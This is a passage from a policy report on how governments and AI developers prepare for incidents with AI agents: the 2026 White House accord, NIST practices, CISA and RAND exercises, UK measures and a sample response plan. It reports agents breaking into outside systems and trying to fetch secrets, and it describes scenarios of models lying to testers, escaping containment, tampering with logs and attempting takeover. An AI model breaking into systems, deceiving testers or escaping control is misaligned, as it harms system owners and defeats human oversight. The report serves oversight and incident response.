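The most prominent American response to the summer's incidents was a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on September 29 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

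Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text, in which each company promises to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement and receives the reports.

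The accord has no legal force, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. Each company can therefore choose an auditor and a standard that suit it. The signatories accept that turning the promises into law may make sense later.

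A public promise can still have legal consequences. If a company told customers that an outside auditor was checking its models when none was, the FTC could treat that as deception. Most failures to keep the accord's promises would be harder to prove because its wording is vague. "Robust" controls can mean almost anything, so an agent breaking into another network would not prove that the company broke its promise.

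CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House and the signatories agreed on deadlines on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The public can check whether the companies meet these dates, but the auditors report to the company's board, not to the government.

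## Plans and exercises before a report arrives

The companies that signed the White House accord now have deadlines for their preparations. The agencies that will receive their reports can also prepare. Preparation months in advance could have prevented many of the delays in 2026. For example, Services Australia could have checked its inbox at night or telephoned OpenAI without a new law.

### What a government can settle beforehand

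A developer needs a government phone number that someone will answer at 3 a.m., and the government needs one for each developer. If each official on a list of three answers 80% of night calls, a developer who tries all three will reach someone 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% of the time, provided the officials don't miss calls for a shared reason, such as being on the same flight. Staffing a desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five employees once holidays are counted. That is a third of the 15 staff that Kraprayoon and colleagues planned for their coordinator, so a small office should probably use an on-call rota instead.

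The official who answers a developer's report must know what they may do without approval. On October 22, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. An official who has to find a minister before closing a website will lose hours. A plan could let the duty officer warn other agencies and close any non-essential site for 24 hours, and leave longer closures to someone senior. It should also protect officials from blame for a reasonable false alarm, or they will still seek the minister's approval before acting.

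Lawyers can approve an information request in advance, with blanks for the model, the dates and the decision the information will inform. They can also approve a contract with an independent evaluator. METR and Redwood Research reached their agreement with OpenAI on July 29, nine days after the company found that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If a standing contract already covered confidentiality, payment and publication, the parties would only have to negotiate which questions the evaluator will investigate. Security clearances take longer than either document, so the office should start with the clearances.

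The rule for telling the public needs a deadline, because investigators can always find a reason for one more check. For example, the rule could be that the affected organization hears at once, and the public hears when the flaw is fixed or after 14 days, whichever comes first, unless a named official records a reason to wait. A developer's all-clear can be mistaken, as OpenAI's was in July, so the rules should also require the office to check a second time, a week or two after the first, before it closes a case.

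### Three imagined emergencies

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how well the US government could detect and handle an AI emergency. They chose a threat, wrote a plausible scenario, listed ways the government could detect, prevent or respond to it, and then looked for gaps. The method does not require agreement on how likely the threat is, but it rests on assumptions, including that AI could speed up AI research and that developers may be unable to control what their agents pursue.

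In the first story, a company loses control of its model. The previous generation made the company's research two to three times faster, and early estimates suggest the new one will make it ten times faster. The safety team wants to slow down, but the leadership refuses because a less careful competitor might catch up. Tests suggest that the model may soon be able to break out of its secure environment, and the testers doubt they could tell if it was lying. The story ends with an attempted takeover. Wasil and colleagues call this version quite unlikely.

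In the second story, the company has the same model but is more cautious and wants to pause for a few months. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and runs the model without proper safeguards. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model that could help people make biological weapons. The model's safeguards passed the tests, but within months someone finds a cheap way to bypass them. In both stories, Wasil and colleagues put nearly all their effort into prevention, because nobody can recall copied weights.

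They found gaps at three points:

- **Detection.** The developer's employees notice the danger first, and the government may hear late. The 2023 executive order then in force covered the results of safety tests but not a worrying ability that staff noticed in ordinary work.
- **Escalation.** A junior official who gets the report may not know whom to tell, and a senior one may not see why a model that is good at AI research is a security threat.
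- **Response.** Officials had only recently begun to think about many of the scenarios, and nobody was sure what the right response would be.

The events of 2026 show the second gap most clearly. OpenAI's Medicare email took five days to get from Services Australia to the Australian Signals Directorate.

Wasil and colleagues recommend addressing the first gap with regular interviews of developers' researchers, perhaps monthly. One OpenAI team knew around May 26 that agents had reached the internet, 46 days before the Hugging Face break-in began, so at least one monthly interview would have fallen in between. A researcher might not have mentioned this unprompted, but an interviewer would have been more likely to hear about it by asking whether any agent had reached a system it was not supposed to.

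The plan for the first scenario is the weakest part. Under it, the government would halt development of the model, secure its weights and gather experts in the first 48 hours. But without a clear legal power to halt a training run, the plan could stall at its first step. The later steps, which include nationalizing AI development or signing a treaty with China, are openly speculative.

### What became of the ten recommendations

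The US government has published some advice on preparing for incidents, but it is written for companies. On October 16, 2026, the standards agency NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists drills, severity scores, a channel for outsiders' reports, independent auditors and ways to cut off an agent quickly. The agencies also advise companies to start or resume a run only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk. That advice would have been useful to OpenAI when it restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7, about three months before the practices were issued.

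In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the practices leave victims of such incidents exposed. Parnes writes as a security vendor with services to sell to those victims, but the Medicare case supports the complaint.

The table compares the recommendations of Wasil and colleagues with what is publicly known. Agencies may have done more in private.

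| Recommendation | Acted on? | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular interviews with developers' staff | No sign | The White House meets company representatives, which is not the same as questioning researchers |
| A hotline staffed by AI security experts | No sign | The Super Intelligence Force demands immediate reports, but little is public about who would answer at night |
| Government auditors inside companies | Partly | Companies in the accord promise outside auditors, who report to the company's board |
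| An AI emergency unit | Partly | The Force does some of this work, under leaders with other full-time jobs |
| More expertise and awareness | Yes | CAISI tests models, and Congress and several agencies are looking into the summer's incidents |
| Emergency plans with triggers | Partly | A classified threshold for cyber capabilities, and the October practices for companies |
| Regular drills | Partly | Two CISA exercises in 2024; the October practices recommend drills to companies |
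| Protection of model weights | Partly | The October practices warn about agents that copy weights, but they are voluntary |
| Clear roles for agencies | Partly | The Force coordinates, but no agency clearly leads when a developer loses control of a model |
| International coordination | Partly | An incident channel with China; existing links between CAISI and UK AISI |

The government has mostly asked companies to handle auditors and drills, which Wasil and colleagues wanted it to handle itself. A company's drill can show whether its staff can stop an agent, but not whether federal officials would respond when the company calls.

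### What exercises have found

CISA ran the first federal tabletop exercise on AI in June 2024. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented emergency in their real roles. More than 50 specialists from government and industry met at a Microsoft office in Virginia and spent four hours on a scenario about a cyberattack involving an AI system. About 150 people took part in a second exercise that September, hosted by Scale AI in San Francisco, with a scenario about an attack on a financial firm.

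CISA has published little about what went wrong in either exercise. The exercises mainly produced a playbook, issued in January 2025, which has checklists of what companies should tell CISA and each other about an incident and describes how CISA would use the information. It deals mostly with attacks on AI systems. In the 2026 incidents the AI system was the attacker, a difference that the October practices make explicit. The checklists therefore need new entries, such as what the operator had told the agent to do.

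RAND, a research organization that has run crisis games for the US government since the Cold War, came closer to the events of 2026. In a 2025 report on loss-of-control emergencies, it divided the work into detection, escalation and containment, much as Wasil and colleagues do, and argued that governments and developers need a shared definition of loss of control before they can agree on when to raise the alarm. In one of its games, "Robot Insurgency", players act as the President's senior security advisers during cyberattacks that disrupt the United States and turn out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls.

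The players spent much of their effort working out who was responsible for the attack. If a foreign government is behind it, the President may want to retaliate, but if the AI agents are acting on their own, he may need that government's help to find the computers they run on. In July, Hugging Face faced the same question of who was responsible. The players also wanted faster technical analysis, sturdier infrastructure and plans made in advance.

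RAND has also looked at what a government could do if a dangerous model had spread across the world's computers. It considered destroying electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, shutting down the internet, and using other AI systems against the rogue one. None looked promising, which is a reason to focus planning on the first hours, when one company can still switch the model off.

A game can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to lead, or that the only person who can approve a shutdown has no deputy. It cannot show how likely the emergency is, because its designers chose the scenario. Players also know that nobody will lose a job or a customer over their decisions, so they may order a shutdown more readily than they would in a real emergency.

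An exercise can expose a problem that then goes unfixed. Between January and August 2019, the US health department led other federal agencies and 12 states in Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a new flu strain spreading from China. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge. The same confusion returned when Covid-19 arrived a few months later.

A cheaper drill would measure how quickly an agency responds. An office could send the text of OpenAI's Medicare email to one of its own agencies without warning and time how long someone takes to call the developer's number. Australia took 12 days to do so after the real email arrived.

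### The UK measures of October 12

The British government announced plans of its own after the Medicare breach. In a speech on October 12, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Britain's early child labour laws achieved little until a factory inspectorate began work in 1833 with four inspectors. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament the same day, gives the details of the plans.

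In its most concrete measure, the government extended two pilot programmes that had used AI to find and fix 1,352 flaws in 18 departments' software. It also promised a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, though the statement later describes this as "developing our plans" with the NCSC, UK AISI and the digital department. The third measure was to consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, could cover near misses and loss of control.

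Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, pointed out that the announcement contained no new power, no timetable and no duty on developers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* also quotes her concern that incident reporting might apply only to the victims, meaning the operators of essential services. She was right about the announcement, though the government acted quickly on one part of it.

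A week later, on October 19, the UK government tabled an amendment to the Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation and a consultation will follow. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the amendment as giving the government broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

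In *Cyber security*, Miller describes a narrower clause that lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a power that applies only after an incident can still be broad. But if Miller's description is right, the clause would not help with a report of a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet.

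When MPs debated the Bill in late November, the minister had no ready example of what the clause would cover. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary under the Bill. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, describes one that nobody would have to report, in which one of the company's own agents tried to fetch secrets from its live systems before the company's defences stopped it. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, the government also rejected a "kill switch" amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, arguing that Britain cannot turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere.

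A document that UK Parliament has published on the Bill suggests marking incident reports when a machine-learning system was involved, which would add one line to a form. The national cyber response team would pass the marked reports to UK AISI, which could spot a repeated failure and warn other sectors. It is unclear whether the government will adopt the idea.

A cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, before the plans were finished. The department announced disruption to its online services on Friday, November 27, and later confirmed the attack. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on Monday that the attackers had apparently used AI tools. He said the government was "prepared for this scenario" and had taken services offline as a precaution. Payments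 continued, and the department had found no evidence of lost customer data. Burnham also ordered an expert review of the department and a rapid check of the rest of government, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

The quick decision to disconnect suggests that somebody had the authority to make it. But the government has not said that an agent escaped anyone's control, so the attack tested its ordinary cyber plans, not the ones it announced in October.

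Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI on November 30, with himself as chair, and called on developers to report incidents quickly, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The October budget package included another £120 million for UK AISI. On December 1 the Bill was still not law, and a National Cyber Action Plan was due the following week, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The government does not appear to have published its plan for incidents involving agents.

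### Fixed triggers or case-by-case judgement

*From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a framework in which developers choose triggers in advance, such as unusual patterns of use, and set out in a playbook who does what when one occurs. The possible responses range from blocking particular users to shutting down the model. Like the NRC's criteria for sending an inspection team, a trigger sets off a step without further debate. A government can build its plan the same way.

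A trigger is useful mainly because it works when people would rather believe that nothing is wrong. If OpenAI had had a rule that a senior person must be woken for any scan outside the test, its on-call staff would have had to defend their explanation of the June 27 alert to that person.

Triggers go out of date, though, and those based on test scores do so fastest. Suppose a government sets one at four times the length of cyber task that models can complete today. If *d* is the time in which that length doubles and *k* is the multiple, models reach the trigger after

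t = d × log₂ k.

UK AISI first measured a doubling time of eight months, so two doublings would take 16 months. ITPro reports that by February 2026 AISI's estimate had fallen to under five months, which cuts the time for two doublings to less than ten. A committee that reviews the trigger once a year would be too late at the newer rate, though it would have been in time at the earlier one. Each score-based trigger should therefore expire within one doubling time.

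Triggers based on events last longer, because an agent on someone else's server is a problem however capable it is, but they need careful wording. The October practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's limits. In some of Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, testers told the models they were in a simulation when the models could reach real systems. A lawyer could argue that those models did as they were told, so their actions were not "uninstructed". "An agent entered a system whose owner had not agreed" is a better trigger, because nobody has to work out what the agent was told.

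Judgement is better than fixed triggers for choosing the response, since the same event may need a telephone call in one case and a recall in another. The plan could use fixed triggers to decide who is alerted and by when, and let those people decide what to do. Anyone should be able to escalate a report that meets no trigger, but only a named official should be able to cancel the alert for one that does. The official should give a written reason, which makes it easier to find out later whether the trigger or the official was wrong.

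### A sample plan

This plan is illustrative. No government has adopted it, and an office should change the times and roles after its first drill.

The duty director should be woken at once if an agent has entered a system without the owner's consent, a model has tampered with its logs, a copy of the model may exist outside the developer's control, outsiders can already use a dangerous capability, or the developer cannot say whether the activity has stopped.

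| Time | Who | What they do | Go further if |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Duty officer | Call the developer back on a known number. Ask what the model did or can do, which outside systems it reached, who can use it and whether its access has ended. Ask for logs and the exact model version to be kept. Make sure the affected organizations know. Issue a tracking number and a provisional rating. | Harm is continuing: start containment before finishing this list |
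| First day | Duty director | Name a lead agency. Send the prepared information request. Warn agencies with similar systems. Collect private estimates from three to five vetted experts. Set the next decision and its deadline. | The experts disagree about a fact that would change the response: check it that day |
| First week | Lead agency | Compare the developer's answers with records it does not control. Commission the one test most likely to change the decision. Choose a response, and write down what would make it stronger or end it. | The release date or the harm will come before the test result: seek a temporary restriction |
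| First month | Lead agency and central office | Check whether the warning or restriction worked. Tell the public by day 14, unless a named official has recorded a reason to wait. Confirm a second time that the activity has stopped. Close the case or set a review date. Replay it as a drill. | A second report shows the same cause: reopen both cases together |
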